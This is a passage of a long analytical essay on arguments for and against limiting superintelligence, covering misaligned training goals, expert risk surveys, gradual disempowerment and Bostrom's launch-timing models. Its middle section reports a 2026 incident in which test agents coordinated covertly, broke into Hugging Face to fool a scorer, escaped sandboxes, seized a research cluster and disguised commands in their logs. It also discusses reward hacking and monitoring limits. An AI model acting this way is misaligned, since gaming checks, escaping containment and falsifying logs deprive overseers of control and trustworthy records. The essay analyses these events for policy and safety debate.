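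### Why would a trained system have aims that nobody chose?

Developers reward what a model does, but they can't directly see why it does it. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that aims to write correct programs will earn the reward, and so will one that aims to make the tests pass by any means. The two behave alike until an easier way to pass appears, such as editing the tests. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can predict with any certainty how a system would act in situations unlike its training.

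Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more surviving descendants, but it gave them a liking for sugar and sex rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. Humans went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. Someone who had watched our ancestors only on the savanna would have had little chance of predicting either.

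The comparison with natural selection is weak because nobody supervised that process, whereas developers choose the training examples, test the model as they go and retrain it when it misbehaves. Today's chatbots usually do roughly what people ask. The researchers at MIRI reply that good behavior on familiar tasks doesn't reveal which aim is producing it. They also note that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit flaws in their scoring and lie to users despite their makers' efforts to prevent it.

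### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026 most of the evidence on this point came from small incidents. In July of that year OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

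On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that all the sandboxes could reach, writing the message in the names of directories it created. Other agents found the request and replied the same way. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. It later found a way to upload a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to help. By that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

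Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked so that the agents could fool it. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reached this conclusion after spending six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) and others had first reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scoring program would disqualify anyone who had not used the intended weakness. But OpenAI's version of the program checked only the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

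The evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model produces as it works. This text may not fully explain what drives a model, but it is unusually frank. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorized. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, and over 90 percent of them joined it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

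Some agents also tampered with the logs. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The disguised commands that investigators found were small tests, and more careful ones would have been harder to find. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents' deception rarely seemed aimed at people. It was aimed at the scorer, but a falsified log misleads human readers just as well.

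Before the Hugging Face incident, an agent had taken over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

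There is strong evidence that training can produce aims nobody chose. OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced the habit. Agents also adopted each other's goals, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access for the group.

METR's findings are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The aims it found were narrow and mostly concerned a test score. Some agents wrecked or ended their own runs to get information for the rest, which shows them working toward something beyond their own task but is unlike the self-preservation that many stories of AI takeover assume. The agents also got in each other's way, and in the period METR studied they never found a general way to beat the scorer. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions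 of how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

Carelessness at OpenAI, a more ordinary explanation, could also explain the incident. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold or more. The company was not running its chain-of-thought monitoring system on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but this may be a generous test because the company improved the system with hindsight. Staff had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the first outage in July did not understand how much that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)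 lists several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

Developers nonetheless say that agents are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards now have to work as fast as the agents do. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta and one of the September paper's 22 authors, said that people need AI to monitor AI agents because human ability is no longer enough, as 정 (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*. METR's investigators had too many long transcripts to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If people must rely on one AI to check another, their control also depends on the checker having the right aims.

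### Would those aims conflict with human survival?

A machine could threaten people without hating them. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are useful for almost any goal, so very different goals can lead to the same behavior, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The July agents collected passwords and administrator rights for this reason, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to collect energy and raw materials for the same reason. Scher and colleagues write that this could end in extinction, either because the AI kills people to prevent them from building a rival or because people die as a side effect of its other projects.

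LeCun has objected that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence alone. He seems right about the urge, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The July agents broke into Hugging Face because it looked useful, though nobody had given them a wish to conquer it. LeCun also thinks that engineers can build in rules that a machine must obey. Bengio replies that nobody can write down completely what is unacceptable. When a goal is hard to reach within the rules, a capable system will tend to look for an interpretation that fits their wording but not their intent, much as a company's lawyers do with tax law. Legislators can close a loophole after a company finds it, but Bengio doubts that this could be done many times with a superintelligence.

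A superintelligence might also choose to trade with people or leave them alone. Bengio answers that bargains hold when neither side can be sure of defeating the other, and that a superintelligence might be sure. This shows that we couldn't count on a bargain, but not that the machine would prefer to kill us. Aims that differ from ours could still include slight regard for people, and sparing them might take a superintelligence very little effort or resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires nearly all the aims that training might produce to be fatal, and this premise has the least evidence behind it. Bengio's argument requires only that a sizeable share of them be fatal or leave people permanently powerless, which is much easier to believe.

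### Is there really no second try?

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents. If the first real failure of a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves them unable to intervene, nobody can use its lessons. Developers can learn from failures in weaker systems first, as OpenAI did when it changed its monitoring and sandboxes after the July incident, which killed nobody. But MIRI's researchers argue that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems powerful enough that people could not recover from a mistake. Tests on a model that can't escape its makers give limited evidence about how a more capable one would behave if it could. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, because the practice systems and the dangerous one might be only months apart.

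Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea of one sudden, decisive test. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the much slower work of building products and getting people to use them. Hospitals, courts and power companies take decades to adopt new tools, partly because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity of which a machine could have vastly more than we do. They focus on power, the ability to change the world, which people have gained mostly from technology rather than from better brains. They expect people who use AI to keep gaining power.

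Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that safety depends on giving a machine the right aims. Engineers already control unreliable parts by restricting what each one can access, auditing them, and fitting automatic cutoffs, and the two expect similar methods to work on AI. They also argue that no one would trust a system with important decisions until it had proved itself on smaller ones. A machine that followed orders so literally that it caused harm would fail early, in a minor job, and would not be given the power to do more damage.

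The July break-in partly supports each side. The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend were available, and by OpenAI's account they would probably have prevented it. But the main model was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release. It broke into another company during a test, before it had any customers or had earned anyone's trust in a smaller job. Slow adoption does not protect against that. An agent that can alter its own record might also pass the early trials meant to expose it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the law should require the missing safeguards, and that such a requirement falls far short of banning superintelligence. Whether their answer succeeds depends on how long such safeguards keep working as AI systems improve, which can't be determined from the record of today's models.

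The comparison with earlier dangers also has limits. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a nuclear weapon is an instrument and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. He adds that physicists could calculate the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, and the scientists closest to the work say they have no method of controlling it.

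Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that recursive self-improvement appears as a serious concern in the EU AI Act and in an American national security memorandum, though it concedes that the killer robots are fiction. Industry researchers also study superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, says that human-level AI was "far-fetched speculation" only a decade ago. Some critics dismiss all of this as science fiction, but where an idea first appeared matters little, since Butler was writing satire when he described machines that people could no longer do without.

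The most confident claims that a superintelligence would kill everyone are hard to test. Nobody can lay out the steps by which it would do so, and defenders reasonably reply that a novice can't name the moves by which a chess champion will beat him either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares as a trial case for a method of assessing safety decisions. It found that where uncertainty is this high, support may have to come from theory and structure, because direct measurements of the system are not available. Such support can make a disaster plausible, but it can hardly justify the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

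### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The largest survey dates from late 2023, when the research group AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and those who worry about the risks of AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply.

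Prominent individuals tend to give higher figures. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei's wording covers disasters that most people would survive, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Paul Christiano long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He gave no percentage in the remarks it quotes.

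There is less data on what researchers think about an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Field and colleagues describe a widespread belief that AI will change the world more than any earlier technological revolution because it will be able to automate its own development. The interviews help explain how researchers reason, but a sample of 25 can't establish how common each view is.

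People chosen for their forecasting record have been far less alarmed. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 169 participants, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, which is a reason to trust their forecasts less but doesn't show that they are wrong about extinction.

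Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count and no accepted theory for deriving a probability. This is a good objection to treating 5 percent or 20 percent as a measurement, and it applies equally to 0.38 percent and to the assumption that the chance is too small to matter. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10 percent would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Bengio concludes from the same uncertainty that developers should hold back until they can show that their systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer measures that help whichever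 forecast is right, such as stronger defenses against cyberattacks, and they regard a ban as a bet on one forecast.

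## Would limits be needed even if machines did as they were told?

Aguirre thinks many of the dangers of superintelligence would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely, and the heads of OpenAI have come to a similar view. In a statement on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Mint, *‘People must remain in control of future’*). Earlier that month, Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).

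### The patient and the surgeon

People do not lose control of something just because they don't understand it. A patient who knows no anatomy still controls her surgeon in most of the ways that matter to her. She decides whether to have the operation and what it is for. She can get a second opinion, leave if she loses confidence, and tell afterwards whether her knee still hurts.

Much of this would be harder with a superintelligence. Another surgeon can understand the first one's work, but only another AI could check a plan that no person can follow. The patient can judge her knee within months, whereas a government that let an AI redesign its financial system might wait decades to learn whether the change was good. It might also be impossible to stop relying on the AI. The passage that alarmed Bill Joy described a society too dependent on its machines to switch them off, which could happen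 even if the machines were perfectly obedient.

A patient choosing a treatment knows roughly what she is choosing between, such as less pain and a longer recovery. A superintelligence might find thousands of plans that no person had thought of, and would have to present a few of them in simple terms. Its descriptions would strongly influence which plan people told it to carry out, even if it did not intend to mislead them.

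One could reply that a truly aligned machine would take into account that people want to stay in charge. It would explain itself as well as it could and turn down any task whose results its users couldn't judge. This is a good reply. Altman and Brockman's conclusion does not follow automatically, because a machine can be far beyond our understanding and still stop when we tell it to. But people would be relying on the machine's restraint, with no independent way to tell perfect aims from nearly perfect ones, so they might not know when to tell it to stop.

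The claim is therefore most convincing as a point about checking, which developers already find somewhat difficult. Brockman has said that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The point about checking also explains why Altman wants to set the limit relative to people and would let it rise as human capabilities grow. He worries about the gap between people and machines, which better tools for understanding AI would narrow.

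Even if machines obeyed perfectly, it would also matter whom they obeyed. Aguirre expects superhuman AI to absorb much of the economy into systems run by a handful of companies, and those companies might take over governments or be taken over by them. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman warned in September about power concentrating in a single person or company. If anything, better alignment would make this danger worse, because an army that never disobeys is more useful to a dictator.

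### Losing influence without a rebellion

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic denied wanting one, though he had told The New York Times in February that in "safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei distinguished automating tasks from governing. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he holds that AI may drive cars and design cancer drugs by itself, but that legitimate democratic processes must continue to govern society.

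*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if each machine did what its owner asked. The loss would come through a long series of reasonable decisions about particular tasks, without anyone deciding on a handover.

They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now partly because none of them can run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of national income has gone to pay for labor. Shops in rich countries sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

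If AI could do most office work better and more cheaply than people, firms would have to put it in charge of purchasing and investment or lose business to competitors that did. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for their workers, but have few such costs for software. Students who expect a profession to disappear stop training for it, which gives firms another reason to automate. Workers may get little warning. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

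As people earn less, they control less of what the economy produces. In the milder outcome, they remain wealthy, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but a growing share of economic activity has nothing to do with what they want. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, so necessities become unaffordable even though entertainment costs almost nothing.

Culture has so far depended on people in a similar way. Ideas need people to spread them, so a belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and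 a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in a model from another company.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police content, because they might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines for its security would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' consent. Elections might continue, but ministers would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and even what the existing law is.

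Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI profits and share out the money would only move the problem from the economy to the government, because people who live on government payments have little economic leverage over the government that supports them. In their account, each attempt to protect people in one area relies more on another area that is also becoming less dependent on them. If people eventually can't secure the resources they need to live, they could go extinct.

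The weakest step in this argument is the inference that if nobody needs people's work, nobody will listen to them. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. Politicians court pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. Governments can therefore have other reasons to respond to people, though Norway's officials and soldiers are still human, and it is hard to know how much that matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes uninterrupted technological progress, as do similar scenarios, according to the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). If progress stalled while hospitals and armies still needed people, disempowerment would stop partway.

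Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, a cap on capability may not be the best response. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends managing this risk largely by shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met. A law could require human judges and generals however capable the machines became. Amodei also accepts that some uses of AI may have to slow down or stop to give workers time to adapt. But such rules become harder to keep as machines improve, since a country with human generals would be at a growing disadvantage against one without them. A ceiling on capability would stop that disadvantage from growing, and this is the best reason to think that gradual disempowerment calls for one.

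Others expect more capable machines to increase people's influence. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, predicts that AI will give people more capability and agency, and that what they can do with it will far exceed what they could do with steam engines or electricity. People who can't program can already describe an app and have it built. OpenAI's November statement gives human empowerment as the reason both to build smarter AI and to limit it, which is consistent if the benefit to people peaks at some level of capability. Something like this happened in chess. For some years after a computer first beat the world champion, a person working with a program could beat a program alone, but programs eventually became so strong that the human partner added very little. Whether other work will follow the same course is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

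### Should people mind being surpassed?

Some opponents of superintelligence object to it regardless of what the machines would do. In his first encyclical, published in May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed, and he warned against reducing people to data, cogs or commodities. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont took up the Pope's words in an October essay for The Atlantic, which the Ukrainian site inshe.tv describes. Sanders attacks technology leaders who, he believes, are ready to give up humanity's place to machines. He cites a 2017 essay in which Altman wrote that people might become the first species to design its own descendants, and Elon Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's operating system.

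Sanders argues that a few billionaires have no right to make this choice for everyone. Even someone who would welcome more capable successors could agree with that, and OpenAI's leaders concede part of it. They wrote that laboratories alone should not decide how far AI should surpass people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). But Sanders also endorses the Pope's stronger claim that humanity must never be surpassed. That claim calls for a permanent ban, since even a safe superintelligence would surpass us. The bill Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence only until a federal body could guarantee its safety. The polls he cites don't show that the public shares the Pope's view either. They found that 73 percent of Americans fear AI could threaten human survival, which is a worry about danger rather than about being surpassed.

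Being surpassed is not obviously bad in itself. People still enjoy chess, though they can no longer beat the best programs. Catholic teaching bases human dignity on being made in God's image rather than on ability, so a cleverer machine could not take it away. The Pope's objection to machines replacing people is easier to defend, because people who were replaced might no longer run their own affairs. Altman has a similar worry. On 16 November he said it would be a terrible sales pitch to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for living like a Labrador, pampered by machines but with no say over their future, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). He and Jakub Pachocki have also written that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing, according to The Decoder's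 *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

People who give up self-government and are looked after by machines, as Labradors are by their owners, may well be happy. Someone who thinks only contentment matters has little reason to refuse that bargain, but someone who values self-government will refuse it even if the machines keep every promise. More research on AI won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what people should value.

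Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?*, a reply to an earlier warning by Sanders, questions whether human control is worth defending in its present form. It argues that a wiser mind in charge might be an improvement, since humans used their intelligence to organize the slave trade and to administer famines in Ireland and Bengal while grain was shipped to the imperial power. The article is right that "human control" has often meant control by a few. But it gives no reason to expect wisdom from machines that the same few are building, and even if a wise machine governed us well, we would no longer govern ourselves.

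### What people might owe to machines

Sanders also complains that Amodei is open to the possibility that AI models are conscious. But if they could be conscious, that would be another reason for caution, for the machines' sake.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson made the best-known argument of this kind in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people design robots, including their goals, and so can choose whether to make something to which they would owe duties. She thinks they should choose not to. Engineers could, for example, back up a robot's memory elsewhere, so that nobody in a burning building would have to choose between saving the robot and saving a person. The paper does not defend cruelty, despite its title. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), Bryson concluded that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would owe duties.

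Bryson's rule is hard to apply to neural networks. Developers do not write the weights themselves, and scientists have no accepted test for consciousness, so a company could break the rule without knowing it. The rule also restricts what kind of machine people build, whatever its capability, since a system that proves theorems no person can follow might feel nothing while a much less capable one might suffer. If a superintelligent machine had interests of its own, controlling it would become a moral problem. Keeping it permanently obedient would look like slavery, but freeing it might mean giving up control of the future. People could avoid that dilemma by not building the machine.

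Klotz (2026) asks in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* whether general intelligence is good even for those who have it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years with little change, about 1,500 times as long as humans, who have already invented ways to destroy themselves. Klotz thinks general intelligence itself creates this danger, so even a well-aligned AGI would face it too. He concludes that anyone who creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for giving it the conditions to flourish, though he does not call for an end to AI research.

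Klotz's comparison is uneven, because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Mammals as a group have lasted around 200 million years. He also chooses lineages that survived, but most extinct species lacked general intelligence too. And people are the only animals that might be able to deflect an asteroid. He is right that nobody has shown general intelligence to be an advantage over millions of years, but one young species is too little evidence that it is a liability.

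### Successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was happy for machines to take our place. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture and eventually go their own way while we faded out like aged parents. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, defended a similar view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no common authority to set its course, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power over time. He therefore considers succession by AI or by AI-augmented people inevitable, and he thinks we should take pride in it.

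Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable rests on factual claims, and an enforceable treaty would refute at least one of them. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean people should welcome succession or hurry it along, just as doctors try to postpone death even though it is inevitable.

Whether succession would be good depends partly on whether the successors would have any experiences, which nobody knows. If they had none, they could fill the galaxy without anyone being there to enjoy it. If they were conscious and happier than we are, someone who thinks that only the total amount of well-being matters, no matter whose it is, would have a reason to prefer them to us. But most people also care about what happens to particular people, and would no more accept this exchange than parents would trade their child for a happier one. Moravec's comparison with parenthood also leaves out that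 parents usually choose to have children, whereas the companies building these machines would be making that choice for everyone alive.

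## What would be lost by stopping or slowing down?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. In 2000 Max More thought it unethical to give up technologies that might save such people, and Andreessen has made a similar complaint about slowing AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he answers Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because old age will kill everyone now alive anyway. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a risky operation but is also in danger without it. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what superintelligence could achieve.

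### What AI has done and what people hope for

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) lists protein folding among the advances that came sooner than people expected. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape, which laboratories used to spend months or years working out. Biologists use the prediction to look for places where a drug might attach. Chemists still have to make the drug, and doctors have to test it on patients.

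The hopes for superintelligence go much further. Bostrom expects it to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. For example, doctors would regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's destroys and kill every cell of a tumor without the side effects of chemotherapy. Nothing in biology obviously rules this out, but no treatment has yet stopped a human from aging.

AI has done more in mathematics, where models now help to prove theorems that people had failed to prove. But a theorem can still be proved ten years later, so delay would do most of its harm in medicine, where a cure that arrives ten years late can't help people who have already died. Delay would also do some harm by slowing economic growth, since people who spend another decade poor don't get that decade back. Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI might raise growth to 10 percent a year, compared with about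 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years. He chose a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt, not as a forecast.

Bostrom also hopes that an aligned superintelligence would protect people from other catastrophes by helping governments avoid wars and by countering engineered diseases. The evidence from present systems is mixed. A model that can find a weakness in Firefox can help people repair the browser or attack it. Bostrom thinks that AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, because it could spread the ability to make biological weapons or push rival states toward war.

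### Could narrower systems provide the same benefits?

AlphaFold only predicts the structure of proteins, so a ban on superintelligence would not affect it. Aguirre's Tool AI would include much more capable programs of this kind. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy, and several others proposed work on aging or on preserving the dead by freezing them.

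Bostrom accepts that specialized AI, or medicine without AI, might produce a treatment for aging, and that this would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, most of them could expect to live another 50 years. They might then sensibly postpone superintelligence for that long while researchers made it safer. He also works through a case in which death rates collapse before anyone launches a superintelligence, but he never estimates how likely that is. A critic in the discussion found the omission strange in a paper that models safety research in such detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow, and that even a successful treatment might be too expensive to reach most of the world.

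His paper adds that new medicines have to go through long clinical trials. But the same trials would delay a superintelligence's medicines, unless it could predict their effects well enough to make trials unnecessary.

Narrow AI tools can do only part of medical research, which also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and noticing when a result makes no sense. If people keep doing those things, research will move at their speed. A system that did all of them would be close to AGI, though people could still insist on approving each step. Narrow AI can probably provide much of the medical benefit expected from AGI, but later, and nobody has good evidence about how much later.

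### When would the gamble lengthen lives?

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares building a superintelligence now with never building one. Let L0 be the average number of years that people now alive have left without it, and L1 the number they would have with it if all went well. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Building it gives people an average of (1 − p) × L1 years, so it lengthens the average life when

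p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom puts L0 at 40 years, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. The gamble then lengthens the average life as long as p is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

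These figures are illustrations. When readers objected to the 97 percent, Bostrom answered that he had meant only to show that life expectancy would rise, not to call such a risk acceptable. However, he had titled his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

Few people propose never building a superintelligence, so it is more useful to ask whether to wait another year. Let m be the chance that a person dies of something else during that year. Someone who waits has to survive the year and then survive a launch at a lower risk. Ignoring the year she lives in the meantime, waiting improves her chances if it lowers p by more than

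(1 − p) × m / (1 − m)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If p is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile when safety research in that year lowers p by more than about 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4 percent. That seems a modest goal for a year's work, though nobody can measure p well enough to know whether it has been met.

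The reduction in risk that would justify a delay varies a great deal between people. For a healthy 20-year-old, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. For someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year, it has to lower the risk by 4.2 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old or ill should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and well. He concludes the same about people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose.

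The formula leaves out later generations and assumes that a successful superintelligence would provide medical treatment to everybody. It also assumes that waiting lowers the risk, which some people dispute, and that death is the worst possible outcome. One reader pointed out that a few powerful people might use a superintelligence they control to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which many would consider worse than dying.

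### How long would Bostrom wait?

In his longer calculations, Bostrom looks for the best launch date if safety research reduces the risk by a steady proportion each year. He then allows for the possibilities that people care less about years in the distant future, that life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, and that a tenth century of life is worth less to someone than her first. The table shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50 percent as he adds each assumption in turn.

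| What the calculation includes | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also, extra years gradually lose value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

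Bostrom says such changes do not overturn his basic result that the best delays are mostly modest. That is right when safety research goes quickly, but when it goes slowly, the best choice swings between launching immediately and waiting 29 years, depending on how people value the future. He also ends up accepting large risks. With risk falling 10 percent a year, the launch date calculated in the last row still carries about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

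Bostrom's preference for short delays also depends a good deal on the death rate he uses. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that everyone has the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. In reality, most deaths come late in life, and only about 1 person in 130 will die in the next year. If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his simplest calculation is eight months. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, it is about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people become more likely to die as they age during the wait. Including discounting and a better quality of life also makes the difference smaller, but the lower death rate still changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a wait of about 2.4 years.

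In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once a finished system exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, and slowly after that. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI would otherwise take five years and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to finish it immediately, if possible, and then pause for about 16 months before launching.

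The recommendation depends on those rates, which nobody has measured. It also depends on a finished system being reasonably harmless while people study it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so a pause before release would not have prevented the attack.

Bostrom then adds safety tests, and the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule based on the results. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Supporters of a conditional prohibition also want a rule of this kind, but they would be very unlikely to accept his level of risk. The average chance of catastrophe at launch ranges from about 4 to 21 percent across the eight scenarios he tries.

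### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones asks how much danger people should accept in order to become richer. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small chance of ending humanity. People should continue as long as

v(c) < g/δ

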